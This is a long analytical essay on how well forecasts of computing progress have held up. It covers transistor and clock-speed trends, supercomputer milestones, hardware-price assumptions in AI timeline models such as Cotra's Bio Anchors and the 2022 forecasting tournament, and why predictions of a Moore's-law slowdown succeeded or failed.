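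Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 that showed no significant improvement over the whole period, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. This selection favours the method somewhat, because a forecaster doesn't know in advance which technologies will keep improving.

For the cost of a transistor, they give 38 years of data, an average change in the logarithm of −0.50 a year and a *K* of 0.24. There are 37 yearly changes, so *m* is 37. For ten years ahead,

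*T* + *T*²/*m* = 10 + 100/37 = 12.7

The central forecast is that cost falls by a factor of e^5, or about 150. The typical error in the logarithm is 0.24 × √12.7, or 0.86. About 95% of cases fall within two such errors of the forecast, which is a factor of e^1.71, or 5.5, in either direction. The next table repeats the calculation for thirty years and for DRAM, whose prices fell almost as fast on average but less regularly.

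| Forecast | Central estimate of the fall in cost | 95% range, simple formula | 95% range, corrected formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor, 10 years | 150-fold | 27 to 820 | 15 to 1,500 |
| Transistor, 30 years | 3.3 million-fold | 95,000 to 110 million | 26,000 to 410 million |
| DRAM, 10 years | 90-fold | 6 to 1,400 | 2 to 3,500 |
| DRAM, 30 years | 730,000-fold | 2,600 to 200 million | 330 to 1.6 billion |

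The thirty-year ranges are too wide for most planning, but the ten-year range for transistors was too narrow to include Intel's figure. On Intel's 2015 chart, the cost of a transistor fell 6-fold between 2004 and 2014, or about 8-fold after inflation. The corrected formula's lower bound was a 15-fold fall. Intel may not define cost exactly as the long series does, but that is unlikely to explain the gap between an 8-fold fall and the central forecast of 150-fold.

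### Why a constant rate wins on average and misses breaks

Projecting a constant rate of improvement requires estimating only one number, so there are few ways to get it wrong. A forecast that includes a slowdown must also get the date and size of the change right, and most of the dates experts gave for the end of transistor shrinking were wrong.

A hypothetical technology with a 3% chance each year of a lasting break in its trend has a 74% chance of going ten years without one. Extending the trend over a decade would therefore usually be more accurate than predicting a break. The chance of going thirty years without a break is only 40%, so extending the trend that far would be wrong more often than not.

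Extrapolating clock speed at its pre-2004 growth rate of about 30% a year would have put the fastest processor of 2024 at about 700 GHz, but the actual figure was 6.2 GHz. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies also have larger shocks, and their fitted relation gives a *K* of about 0.22 for a technology improving at this pace. The bottom of the corrected 95% range is then about 24 GHz, four times the actual speed. The relation was fitted to cost data, so it is only a rough guide to clock speed.

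The break also changes which data a forecaster should use. Across the 53 technologies, forecasts improved with longer histories, up to the 16 years that Farmer and Lafond tested in detail. For clock speed, a longer history made the forecast worse. A forecaster in 2010 who used every year since 1971 would have found growth of 24% a year and predicted 32 GHz for 2020, while one who used only the previous five years would have found no growth and predicted about 3.6 GHz. Intel's fastest desktop chips reached 5.0 GHz in 2018 and 5.8 GHz in 2022.

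### Bell and Gray's projection to 2047

In *The Revolution Yet to Happen*, Bell and Gray (1997), both then at Microsoft, projected that computers would be 10 billion times more powerful by 2047 if processing, storage and networks kept improving 60% a year. They called a gain of at least 100,000 times over the same period "safe to predict".

Bell and Gray built a slowdown into their safe figure. They took a 450-fold increase in transistors per chip by 2010, or 60% a year, from an industry roadmap. Reaching the figure then required growth of only 16% a year for the remaining 37 years. They chose 2010 because experts expected density growth to slow or end then, and Moore would not forecast beyond it.

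About half of the fifty years had passed by 2022. The table compares the two paths with two processors. Intel's 300 MHz Pentium II of 1997 could do about 300 million floating-point operations per second, and Nvidia's RTX 4090 of 2022 can do 83 trillion in 32-bit arithmetic.

| 1997 to 2022 | Increase |
|---|---|
| Forecast, 60% a year throughout | 127,000-fold |
| Forecast, 60% to 2010, then 16% | 2,700-fold |
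| Arithmetic speed, Pentium II to RTX 4090 | 275,000-fold |
| Transistors on the same two chips | 10,000-fold |

Parallel arithmetic speed exceeded the fast path, and transistor count fell between the fast and cautious paths. Single-thread performance fell below both, rising about 110-fold from 1997 to 2018 by Hennessy and Patterson's growth rates, compared with 1,500-fold on the cautious path. Comparing a processor with a graphics card favors the forecast, since most programs can't use the card's full speed.

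The roadmap's memory forecast was also wrong. It projected 8-gigabyte chips in 2010, but the largest DRAM chips that year held half a gigabyte. Samsung's largest, announced in 2023, holds 4 gigabytes.

Bell and Gray wrote that their past hardware forecasts had usually been too conservative and their software forecasts too optimistic. In 1975 Bell predicted that the price of a $1 million computer would fall 20% a year, to $8,000 by 1997, and they judged that forecast accurate. He did not foresee that mass production would cut prices further and put 100 million personal computers a year on the market.

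### The first exaflop supercomputer

The Top500 has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year since 1993 by how quickly they solve a very large set of equations in 64-bit arithmetic. Its first machine above one teraflop (10^12 floating-point operations per second) appeared in June 1997, and its first above one petaflop (10^15) in June 2008. That is a thousandfold gain in eleven years, or 87% a year. A projection at that constant rate puts the first exaflop (10^18) machine in June 2019.

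Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, reached the mark in June 2022, three years late. Press reports said that two Chinese machines had reached it in 2021, but their operators did not submit results to the list.

The slowdown was hard to predict from the Top500 list alone. In June 2013 China's Tianhe-2 took first place with 33.9 petaflops, ahead of the old trend. Extending that trend from there gave an exaflop by the end of 2018, but the record grew only about 47% a year until Frontier. A commenter on the LessWrong post also dates the slower growth of the Top500 to about 2013. Some experts did expect the delay, including Horst Simon of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, one of the list's editors, who gave a talk in 2013 entitled *Why We Need Exascale and Why We Won't Get There by 2020*.

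Performance on the Top500 list reflects spending as well as technology, because a laboratory can build a faster supercomputer by buying more chips and electricity. Performance growth on the list can therefore slow when budgets or power supplies stop growing, even if chips keep improving at the same rate.

The three-year miss looks larger when measured in speed. In June 2019 the fastest machine reached 149 petaflops, and the forecast was almost seven times higher. That error was ordinary by Farmer and Lafond's formula, which gives an expected error of about a factor of ten for eleven years of history, an eleven-year horizon and the shocks typical of a technology that improves this quickly.

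## Hardware prices in forecasts of AI, compared with what happened

As with supercomputers, the size of the AI models that companies can train depends on budgets as well as chips. Forecasts of when AI will be able to do most human work therefore often include a forecast of hardware prices. Some of these price forecasts were wrong by a factor of five to ten, mostly because forecasters started from an incorrect current price. That error has changed their predicted dates for advanced AI much less than their underestimate of how fast algorithms would improve did.

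### How a hardware price enters the forecast

According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg pioneered forecasting AI by estimating how many operations per second the human brain performs and predicting when computers would match it. In 1988 Moravec expected human-level AI in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Kurzweil and Legg each predicted the late 2020s.

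Later forecasters have asked how many operations it takes to train such an AI, and when somebody will be able to pay for them:

largest affordable training run = spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic progress

FLOP per dollar is the total number of operations a dollar buys. It depends on a chip's price and peak speed, how long the chip runs, and how much of that speed it reaches. Algorithmic progress is the factor by which better methods have cut the operations needed for the same result since some base year.

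Suppose a training run needs 10^32 operations with the algorithms of 2020, and a company is willing to spend $100 billion on it. The company can afford the run once a dollar buys 10^21 operations. If a dollar bought 10^18 in 2020, the price per operation has to halve about ten times. If it halves every 2.5 years, the run becomes affordable in 2045; if every 4.1 years, in 2061. But if better algorithms also halve the number of operations needed every 2.5 years, the dates become 2032 and 2035, which are closer together because the forecast depends less on hardware prices when other factors improve faster.

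### Cotra's halving every 2.5 years

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of the foundation Open Philanthropy published a draft report that became known as Bio Anchors. She used comparisons with biology to estimate the computation needed to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. One comparison used the computation a human brain performs during childhood, and another used all the computation performed by the brains of our evolutionary ancestors. Her estimates ranged from about 10^24 to 10^50 operations, and her median date for transformative AI was 2050.

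Cotra assumed that a dollar bought 10^17 operations in 2020 and that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years for about 50 years, then level off. Those 20 halvings would make computing about a million times cheaper, so a dollar would buy about 10^23 operations by 2070.

Matthew Barnett's *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* quotes Cotra's reasons for her figure. Performance per dollar had doubled only every three to four years between 2008 and 2018, and she thought this slower trend probably reflected diminishing returns in chipmaking. But the faster trend before it had lasted much longer and survived more than one change of technology, so she was unwilling to project a ten-year trend over a period several times as long. A technical adviser had also told her that Nvidia's new A100 chip improved on the V100 by enough to suggest a doubling every 2 to 2.5 years.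 Her figure is a compromise between the two trends, and is close to the 2.3-year doubling time that Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* lists for the historical performance per dollar of ordinary processors.

According to passages quoted in Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Cotra also expected chips designed for AI to bring a one-time sixfold gain within five to ten years. Moving data around accounted for 70 to 80% of the cost of a GPU, and designs with more local memory might cut the total cost threefold. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers would give another factor of two. A sixfold gain equals 2.6 halvings of the price, almost two thirds of the four that her forecast required in ten years. In the longer term, she counted on new technologies such as optical computing.

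Cotra called the hardware forecasts the numbers in her report most likely to be "knowably mistaken". She had not interviewed any hardware experts or read the chip industry's forecasts. Judging by the industry's record of predicting clock speed, reading them might not have helped. She considered her forecast most plausible up to about 2040.

In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra concluded that a dollar had bought nearly ten times as many operations in 2020 as she had assumed. She had based her original figure on a V100 rented at about $1 an hour and running at a third of its peak speed, or about 1.4 × 10^17 operations per dollar. But the A100, released in 2020, gave two to three times as much computing per dollar, and large companies paid a half to a third of the public rental price. Developers had also learned to use about half of a chip's peak speed. Cotra multiplied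 these three factors (2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5) to get 9.4.

At the rate she assumed, operations per dollar take eight years to grow by a factor of 9.4. She left the rate unchanged because, as far as she knew, it had roughly held. Five more years of growth at that rate would multiply the corrected starting value by four, to about 3.8 × 10^18 operations per dollar in 2025.

In the same post Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. The price correction was one of her reasons, but she listed several others above it. The most important was that AI might transform the world once it could automate most AI research, even before it could do almost everything else. She also expected profits from AI to pay for more hardware research, which could make chips improve faster than they had in the past.

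### Barnett's objection

Barnett expected the price of computing to keep halving every three to four years, or more slowly as chips approached physical limits. He thought there was about an 80% chance that Cotra's hardware milestones were too optimistic. He cited an estimate by the research organisation Median Group that the price had halved every 3.5 years over the previous decade, as well as the end of Dennard scaling and the slower growth of supercomputers. He found it hard to imagine that progress would suddenly become much faster after slowing for a decade.

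The disagreement hardly matters over five years. Performance per dollar grows 4-fold in that time if prices halve every 2.5 years, which is Cotra's rate, and 2.7-fold if they halve every 3.5 years. Over fifty years, it grows about a million-fold at Cotra's rate and 20,000-fold at the slower one.

So far the evidence favours Cotra's rate for AI chips. If the price of computing halves every three to four years, performance per dollar grows by 19 to 26% a year, whereas Cotra assumed 32%. Epoch AI's estimates for AI chips, made with different methods, range from 30 to 49%. A commenter on Barnett's post had suggested that computing for large AI training runs could get cheaper faster than computing in general, perhaps for ten years, because of specialised chips, better networking and shorter number formats. Barnett's objection was mainly about the decades after that, so a few years of data cannot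 settle it.

Another commenter offered an economic reason to expect slower progress. The cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy takes about 25 years to double. TSMC's Fab 18 cost $17 billion in 2020, when world output was about $85 trillion. If both trends continued, a single factory would cost 1% of world output by about 2047, more than twenty years before Cotra's price decline ends, and all of world output by about 2080. Someone replied that factories also produce more as they get more expensive, so the cost per chip need not rise. That is true while companies can still pay for the next factory, but as the commenter pointed out, they can't build just a fraction of one.

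Barnett also objected that Cotra used single numbers for hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress, so her final range of dates left out the uncertainty about all three. He concluded that the report should not narrow anyone's views on AI dates by much. But as a reader noted, uncertainty about these numbers makes both early and late dates more likely. Barnett's own correction moved the dates later, while more recent data have mostly supported earlier ones.

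### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They worked in teams, exchanged written arguments and could update their forecasts until the end of October.

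One question asked for the lowest price, in 2021 dollars, of 1 GFLOPS (a billion FLOP/s) on a widely used processor by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. In a post written with the institute, Hadshar converted the answers into the units of Cotra's model. The superforecasters' median for 2024 equaled 7 × 10^17 operations per dollar. Their medians for 2024 and 2050 implied that the price would halve every 4.1 years. Only about 31 superforecasters answered the question.

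Their 2024 figure is 5.4 times lower than Cotra's for 2025, but the two figures are based on different prices. The tournament asked for the retail price of a chip at its release, while Cotra estimated what a large company would pay. Hadshar says that the bulk discount of two to three times would explain most of the gap. On a logarithmic scale, the discount explains 41 to 65% of the gap, and the extra year explains a little more. Cotra's faster rate also included gains that only AI developers would see, such as those from shorter number formats, which the tournament's question left out.

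Many forecasters also worked from old data. The question linked to a Wikipedia article that didn't yet list recent chips, and one team reported that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty data. Another participant noted that most forecasters had started from obsolete prices and so predicted future prices higher than buyers were already paying. The forecast for 2024 should have been a short extension of the current price, so these errors didn't come from uncertainty about future chips.

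Some teams gave reasons to expect slow progress, including physical limits, diminishing returns, rare materials and a war over Taiwan. Others expected a return to the faster trend of earlier decades, or a sudden fall in prices from optical or quantum computing. These arguments could affect the figure for 2050, but they have little to do with the price two years ahead.

Epoch AI estimated that by 2023 the best graphics chips provided about 4.2 × 10^18 operations per dollar. This was already higher than Cotra's forecast for 2025. It was also six times the superforecasters' median for 2024 and outside their 90% range. As Hadshar points out, Cotra's forecast was therefore bound to be more accurate than the superforecasters'. At the rate of improvement the superforecasters predicted, the best chips would not have reached the 2023 level until about 2035. On this and related questions, the experts'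 forecasts were usually closer to Cotra's than the superforecasters' were.

The Forecasting Research Institute later checked 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives results on AI benchmarks, climate technology and other subjects, but none on the price of computing. It reports that forecasters underestimated AI progress. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7% probability to the results AI achieved on four benchmarks, including a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while AI experts had given 24.6%.

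Individual forecasters in the tournament did no better than two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but there was still no evidence that it beat the trend rule. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events. Extending the trend should predict the price of computing well over two years, as long as it starts from the right price.

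### A wrong starting price and a wrong rate

An error in the starting price changes every later forecast by the same factor, while the effect of an error in the rate of decline grows with time. Over ten years, a price that halves every 2.5 years falls 16-fold, and one that halves every 4.1 years falls 5.4-fold.

The next table separates the two errors by combining Cotra's starting level with the superforecasters' rate, and the superforecasters' starting level with Cotra's rate. The figures are in billions of billions (10^18) of operations per dollar, and the superforecasters' 2024 median is extended one year at their own rate.

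| Starting level and rate | 2025 | 2035 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's level, 2.5 years | 3.8 | 61 | 3,900 |
| Cotra's level, 4.1 years | 3.8 | 21 | 260 |
| Superforecasters' level, 2.5 years | 0.83 | 13 | 850 |
| Superforecasters' level, 4.1 years | 0.83 | 4.5 | 57 |

In 2035, Cotra's forecast is 13.5 times the superforecasters'. The different starting levels account for a factor of 4.6 and the different rates for a factor of 3. The starting levels contribute more to the gap until about 2039. By 2050 the gap is 69-fold, and the rates account for a factor of 15.

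The implied halving time of 4.1 years also depends on the mistaken starting level, because it is calculated from the growth between the 2024 and 2050 medians. If the superforecasters had started from 4.2 × 10^18 and given the same answer for 2050, the implied halving time would have been 6.9 years. If they had corrected the starting level but kept the 4.1-year halving time, their 2050 figure would have been six times higher. They never gave a halving time themselves, so nobody can tell which they would have done. The 4.1 years is therefore weak evidence of how fast they expected progress to be.

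The chips that companies bought provide another check on Cotra's revised forecast for 2025. An Nvidia H100 costing $26,000 and running continuously for three years at its peak 16-bit speed performs about 3.6 × 10^18 operations per dollar. In Epoch AI's sales-weighted figures, the average dollar spent on AI chips in 2025 bought about twice as many, or 7.3 × 10^18. At half of peak speed, as Cotra assumed, that is 3.7 × 10^18, almost exactly her forecast. But this calculation counts only the price of the chip. Rental prices from January 2026, at half speed and with bulk rates two to three times lower, give 1.6 to 2.7 × 10^18.

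On either basis, the revised forecast was within about a factor of two and a half of the actual figure. The original forecast implied 4 × 10^17 for 2025, which was four to nine times too low. Cotra was right about the rate but wrong about the price at the time, which she could have looked up. The tournament's forecasters made the same kind of mistake two years later.

### How much the hardware error moved the dates

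When Hadshar put the superforecasters' median inputs into Cotra's model, the median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090, and the chance that the necessary computation would be affordable by 2050 fell from 46% to 20%. The two main causes were the superforecasters' forecasts of spending on training runs and, to a lesser extent, of hardware prices. Cotra had assumed a $1 billion run in 2025, with spending doubling every 2.5 years. The superforecasters expected $35 million in 2024, and their forecasts implied a doubling every 8.4 years. Epoch AI's estimates had already passed $35 million by 2023.

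Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published a more detailed model in 2023 to forecast how quickly AI would go from automating some work to automating all of it. In his model, hardware progress depends on how much labour, capital and computing go into chip research, rather than continuing at a fixed rate. It speeds up when investors "wake up" to what advanced AI could earn. In the original settings, the shares of the world's resources going into hardware research grew by about 1% a year before investors woke up. Davidson used the model to predict that AI could automate the whole economy by around 2040.

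John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (2025) updated Davidson's model with Epoch AI's measurements. The table shows how much each input grows per year. Davidson's first and third figures are calculated from the settings Crox lists.

| Growth per year | Davidson's original settings | Measurements Crox used |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | 1.9 times | 2.5 times |
| Hardware performance per dollar | slow | 1.35 to 1.6 times |
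| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.2 times | 3 times |
| Effective computation, all combined | 2.5 times | 12 times |

The measured growth of 12 times a year is 4.8 times Davidson's figure. Algorithms account for a factor of 2.4, or 57% of the error on a logarithmic scale. Spending accounts for about 18%, which leaves roughly a quarter for hardware. The hardware share is only a rough guide because it includes all the rounding in the other numbers.

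*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, attributes even more of the forecast error to algorithms. Alexander judged that Cotra and Davidson were both close on spending and FLOP per dollar. They expected effective computation to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Algorithmic efficiency rose 200% a year, compared with the roughly 30% they had expected. By those figures, algorithms account for 77% of the error, and spending, hardware prices and longer training runs account for the other 23%. Alexander and Crox differ on how fast hardware improved in Davidson's forecast, but neither attributes much more than a quarter of the error to hardware prices.

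At today's pace, the hardware rate matters little. If effective computation grows 10.7-fold a year, it would take 4.9 years to grow 100,000-fold. Replacing Cotra's hardware rate with the superforecasters' would add about three months, and a sixfold error in the starting price would add nine months. Replacing the measured growth in algorithmic efficiency with 30% a year would add more than two and a half years.

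Cotra based her algorithmic forecast mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program called AlexNet had halved every 16 months. She lengthened this to two to three and a half years because she thought progress would be faster on a narrow benchmark than towards transformative AI. Alexander argues that she should have shortened it instead, because matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few improvements left to find, while the most advanced models still had plenty of room to improve. The superforecasters, who were asked about image recognition, gave forecasts that implied a halving every 1.6 years, which was closer to what happened than Cotra's forecast but still much too slow.

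These reviews fairly test old forecasts of inputs by comparing them with measured values. They cannot yet show how wrong Cotra's date was, because the kind of advanced AI she described had not arrived when Alexander wrote, so he compared her date with newer forecasts. Algorithmic progress is also much harder to measure than chip prices. Crox notes that Epoch AI's figure of threefold a year rests on limited data from different tests and cannot separate better algorithms from better training data.

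Crox's results also depend on his judgement of what AI could already do, not only on growth rates. Updating the model's inputs moved full automation from 2040 to late 2034. He then assumed that AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which cut the computation required for full automation from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 operations. That assumption alone moved the date to 2032, and the two changes together moved it to late 2028. His largest revision therefore came from an assumption that is much harder to check than any hardware price.

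According to Alexander's review, the blogger nostalgebraist had objected that Cotra's model rested entirely on the assumption that Moore's law would continue. Alexander answers that AI seems likely to arrive before Moore's law breaks down, in which case the assumption hardly matters. Each point is reasonable, depending on how much computation training requires. If it takes 10^45 operations, only decades of cheaper hardware could make it affordable. If 10^30 is enough, higher spending and better algorithms could provide most of the needed increase within a few years.

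In a reply that Astral Codex Ten published, a reader of the review noted that when Cotra shortened her dates in 2022, she listed about five changes, none of which was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. She had moved toward the later forecasts without correcting the number that Alexander considers her main mistake.

### Hardware in current forecasts

Most current forecasts either take hardware growth from Epoch AI's data or model it as depending on investment. In Crox's central scenario, hardware improves 35% a year, close to Cotra's 32%. The 35 to 60% range he cites would increase performance per dollar 20- to 110-fold in ten years, compared with 16-fold at Cotra's rate.

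Total computing for training has grown much faster than this because companies have increased their spending about 2.5-fold each year. Unless AI seems very close to doing all human work, Crox expects that increase to become impossible around 2030, when the next generation of data centres would cost each leading company hundreds of billions of dollars. If spending stopped growing, training computation would grow only as fast as hardware got cheaper. With algorithms still improving 3-fold a year, effective computation would then grow 4- to 5-fold a year instead of 10- to 12-fold. In Crox's conservative scenario, training computation and algorithmic efficiency each grow only 1.5-fold a year by the early 2030s. If growth were that slow, hardware prices falling more slowly than expected would delay AI by years rather than months.

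The AI Futures Project, which wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, also expects growth in training computation to slow. In the scenario, AI takes over most of its own development in 2027 and soon becomes far more capable than people. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. Continuing at that pace would put this takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029, or between mid-2028 and mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in training computation and in the number of human researchers.

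## Why predictions of a slowdown were wrong, and when they were right

Reviewers could check Cotra's forecast of computing prices because she named a quantity, a rate and a year. Many predictions that computing progress is about to slow down can't be checked because they leave out what to measure, what value would count as a slowdown or a stop, or the date.

### Scoring four predictions

*Moore's Law*, a 2012 article in Scientific American, reports that the chief executive of SanDisk, a flash memory maker, had forecast that a "brick wall" would come in 2014. If he meant flash, he was nearly right, because flash makers stopped shrinking their memory cells at about that time and began stacking them in layers. Processor makers, however, went on shrinking transistors long after 2014.

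The table checks one prediction for each measure against the same requirements. The density prediction comes from the 2015 edition of the industry's roadmap, whose contributors thought making transistors smaller would no longer be economical after 2021, as MIT Technology Review reported. Pat Gelsinger made the clock speed forecast in 2002, when he was Intel's chief technology officer, according to Semiconductor Engineering.

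| Measure | Forecaster | Threshold | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor density | 2015 roadmap | Transistors stop shrinking | 2021 | Wrong for density, which kept rising |
| Clock speed | Gelsinger, 2002 | 30 GHz | 2010 | Wrong: 3.6 GHz |
| Cost per transistor | Or-Bach, 2014 | No further fall after 28 nm | None given | Silicon cost fell about 4% a year to 2022, but design costs may have cancelled the gain |
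| Performance per dollar | Superforecasters, 2022 | 7 × 10^17 operations per dollar | End of 2024 | Wrong: the best chips gave six times as much by 2023 |

Even whether the prediction about density was right depends on what "shrinking" means. Gates are 48 nm apart at both the 5 nm and the 2 nm node, so the prediction was right by that measure. But the spacing of the finest wires fell from 36 to 22 nm, so circuits still took up less space.

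Gelsinger's forecast allowed for a slowdown. Clock speeds had doubled nearly every 18 months for about fifteen years, according to Semiconductor Engineering, and Intel's fastest processor in April 2002 ran at 2.4 GHz. At that rate, clock speeds would have reached almost 100 GHz by 2010. He also forecast ten billion transistors on a chip by 2010, which manufacturers reached about five years late.

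Some predictions of a lower growth rate have held up well. Wikipedia's *Moore's law* (2013) reports that the roadmap's 2010 update predicted that transistor counts and densities would double only every three years after 2013. Nvidia's largest chips provide a rough check. Between 2012 and 2022, their transistor count doubled every 2.9 years and their density every 3.4 years.

### Obstacles and their replacements

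Engineers can usually describe what will stop their current method long before they know what will replace it. Moore said in 2007 that the fundamental limits had been two or three generations away for about as long as he could remember. According to Scientific American, he had worried first about printing features of 1 micrometre and later about 0.25 micrometres, and the industry managed both. Mike Mayberry, then a vice president in Intel's manufacturing group, told the magazine that any single technology runs into limits, but the industry had modified its technology every five to seven years for forty years.

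Some replacements existed in laboratories years before outsiders could count on them. Intel built its first fin-shaped transistor in 2002 and was ready to mass-produce the design in 2011. In 2002, an outsider who understood leakage in flat transistors had good reason to predict the end of shrinking, even though Intel's researchers had already seen a possible way around the leakage.

Clock speed is the best counterexample. A forecaster who in 2004 trusted engineers to find a replacement would so far have been wrong. In 2012 an industry consortium was tracking about 18 candidates to succeed today's transistors, but none has yet replaced them in mass-produced processors.

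The source of an obstacle is a rough guide to whether engineers can get past it. They got past limits that came from a particular lamp, lens or insulator, because they could change it. The limit behind the clock speed stall comes from the thermal energy of electrons, which affects every conventional transistor whatever its shape or material. The guide is only rough because the blurring of light also follows from the laws of physics, and engineers still found ways to print much finer lines.

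### Roadmaps as self-fulfilling targets

A shared forecast can come true because companies plan around it. Moore later said he didn't think anybody had planned a business around his 1975 forecast, but competition soon made steady progress the safest course for companies. In the late 1970s Japanese companies entered the memory chip market, helped by a government research programme. For the 64-kilobit generation they improved a proven design, while most American companies tried several new techniques at once and reached the market almost two years later. By then the Japanese companies had cut their costs and prices.

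American chip companies drew up a national roadmap in 1992, and it became international at the end of the decade. Equipment makers could use it to see years in advance which line widths their customers would need. Without such a plan, a new light source might arrive before the coatings and masks it requires. The Chip Letter argues that a public timetable also restrained companies tempted to move too fast.

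Transistor counts on Intel's chips had been doubling about every two years since the early 1970s, two decades before the first roadmap, which doesn't fit the idea that the roadmap caused the growth. Chipmakers also tended to introduce new nodes earlier than the roadmap planned, according to Semiconductor Engineering, so competition was probably pushing them at least as hard. They completely missed the roadmap's clock speed targets, which suggests that a target can at most set the pace within what is physically possible.

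In February 2016, *The chips are down for Moore's law*, published in Nature, reported that the industry would soon abandon its pursuit of Moore's law. If the roadmap had been holding up the rate of growth, growth should have slowed after the roadmap's last edition appeared that year. But Intel had already announced that it was slowing its pace and postponing its 10 nm chips.

The roadmap's end looks more like a result of the slowdown than its cause. The roadmap also had fewer companies left to coordinate. Communications of the ACM reported that there were four major chip manufacturers shortly before GlobalFoundries gave up on the newest nodes, down from nearly two dozen two decades earlier.

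Targets can also slow progress. If companies planned around the 2010 update, its forecast of slower growth may have helped cause the slowdown. The growth figures alone can't show whether it did.

### More researchers for each doubling

Growth may have stayed steady because companies kept spending more on it. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from a simple identity:

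growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

They took the growth rate from the doubling of transistor counts every two years, which is a logarithmic rate of 35% a year. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers by the average income of American men with a university degree. The result is the number of graduates the money could have hired, although companies also spent it on equipment.

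By this measure, research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Since the growth rate stayed the same, Bloom and colleagues concluded that research productivity had fallen by the same factor, or 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years. Other ways of counting semiconductor research gave factors from 8 to 26. Intel's spending alone gives a factor of 347, but Intel was a very young company in 1971.

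The factor of 18 depends on the growth rate being steady, but not on its being 35%. If growth slowed towards the end, productivity fell by even more.

Over the 43 years studied, transistor counts doubled about 21.5 times while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, so each doubling took about 14% more researchers than the one before. The next table extends that relationship forward, starting from a doubling every two years.

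| Growth of research effort | Gain in 10 years | Gain in 20 years | Doubling time after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.8% a year, as before | 32 times | 1,000 times | 2.0 years |
| 3.4% a year | 21 times | 250 times | 3.0 years |
| No growth | 14 times | 80 times | 4.7 years |

If research effort stopped growing, progress would slow gradually rather than stop. Over ten years the loss would be only about one doubling, which a forecaster could easily mistake for noise. This calculation assumes that difficulty keeps rising smoothly. A hard physical limit would end growth much sooner, however many researchers companies hired.

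A commentary in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to saying that progress has become "harder". After 25 doublings a chip is about 32 million times as dense as at the start, and the next doubling adds as much density as all the earlier ones together. On this view it isn't surprising that the next doubling takes more people. The objection is reasonable if the question is whether each researcher achieves less in absolute terms. But forecasters of Moore's law predict percentage growth, and both sides agree that keeping that growth steady has taken more and more researchers.

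It is harder to show that the extra effort was necessary. Chip companies' sales also grew enormously, and they may have spent more on research partly because they could. Bloom and colleagues measured effort and growth over the same period, so their data can't show how much growth would have slowed with less money. Some of the spending also went to products other than faster processors, and the researchers tried to exclude it by using each company's share of semiconductor patents.

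Research effort can't grow faster than chip sales indefinitely. In 2012 the research firm IDC expected chip sales to rise from $315 billion to $380 billion in four years, or 4.8% a year. Research effort had been growing by 6.8% a year, even after adjusting for increases in researchers' pay. At those rates, research would have taken an ever larger share of sales. Demand for AI chips has since made sales grow much faster, which may have postponed the problem.

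### A definition that moves

Moore's law has survived partly because people changed what they measured. Moore's 1975 chart showed no chips from 1965 to 1968, because he knew of none that came close to the complexity possible in those years. By the early 1980s people mostly applied the law to memory chips, and in 1995 Moore plotted memory chips and processors together. The Sandia paper *It's Time to Redefine Moore's Law Again* treats such changes as normal.

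Intel has continued the habit. Gelsinger promoted a "Super Moore's Law", which counts the transistors on all the chips stacked or joined in one package, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's CEO says Moore's Law is slowing to a three-year cadence*. He said Intel could beat the pace of Moore's law until at least 2031. The number of transistors in a package can rise even if density hardly improves.

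This explains why people still argue about whether the law holds, but it doesn't explain why predictions of physical limits failed. Forecasters who said that nobody could make transistors with channels shorter than 100 nm, or print finer lines with light, were wrong by their own definitions.

### Hutcheson's record and Bohr's ten years

Articles about Moore's law, such as the one in Fortune, tend to list failed predictions of a slowdown, so their examples are a poor sample. Borkar's 1999 warning about power was correct, but it makes a less interesting story. Failed forecasts of continued growth also get less attention. For example, Intel planned in 2012 to introduce its 5 nm node in 2019, but in late 2019 it introduced its 10 nm node.

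G. Dan Hutcheson writes in Chip History's *When the death of Moore's Law was greatly exaggerated* that his personal track record on Moore's law is "38:0", meaning 38 correct predictions and no wrong ones. He doesn't list them, so nobody can check what he measured or whether the predictions were about different events. If they were yearly forecasts that growth would continue, a trend with a 3% chance of breaking each year would still have a 31% chance of lasting all 38 years. Even 38 fully independent successes would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 7.6%.

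Hutcheson's description of the 1996 article shows how easily people can reassess old predictions. He now says that Scientific American asked him and his father to make the case that Moore's law would continue, and that "clearly we got it right". But the article's subtitle was much less confident, and its text gave one condition for a major change in the industry, a permanent rise in the cost per bit of memory. Hutcheson wrote 21 years later that this still hadn't happened. The slight rise in memory prices from 2011 to 2016 doesn't prove him wrong, because no finite series of prices can show that a rise is permanent.

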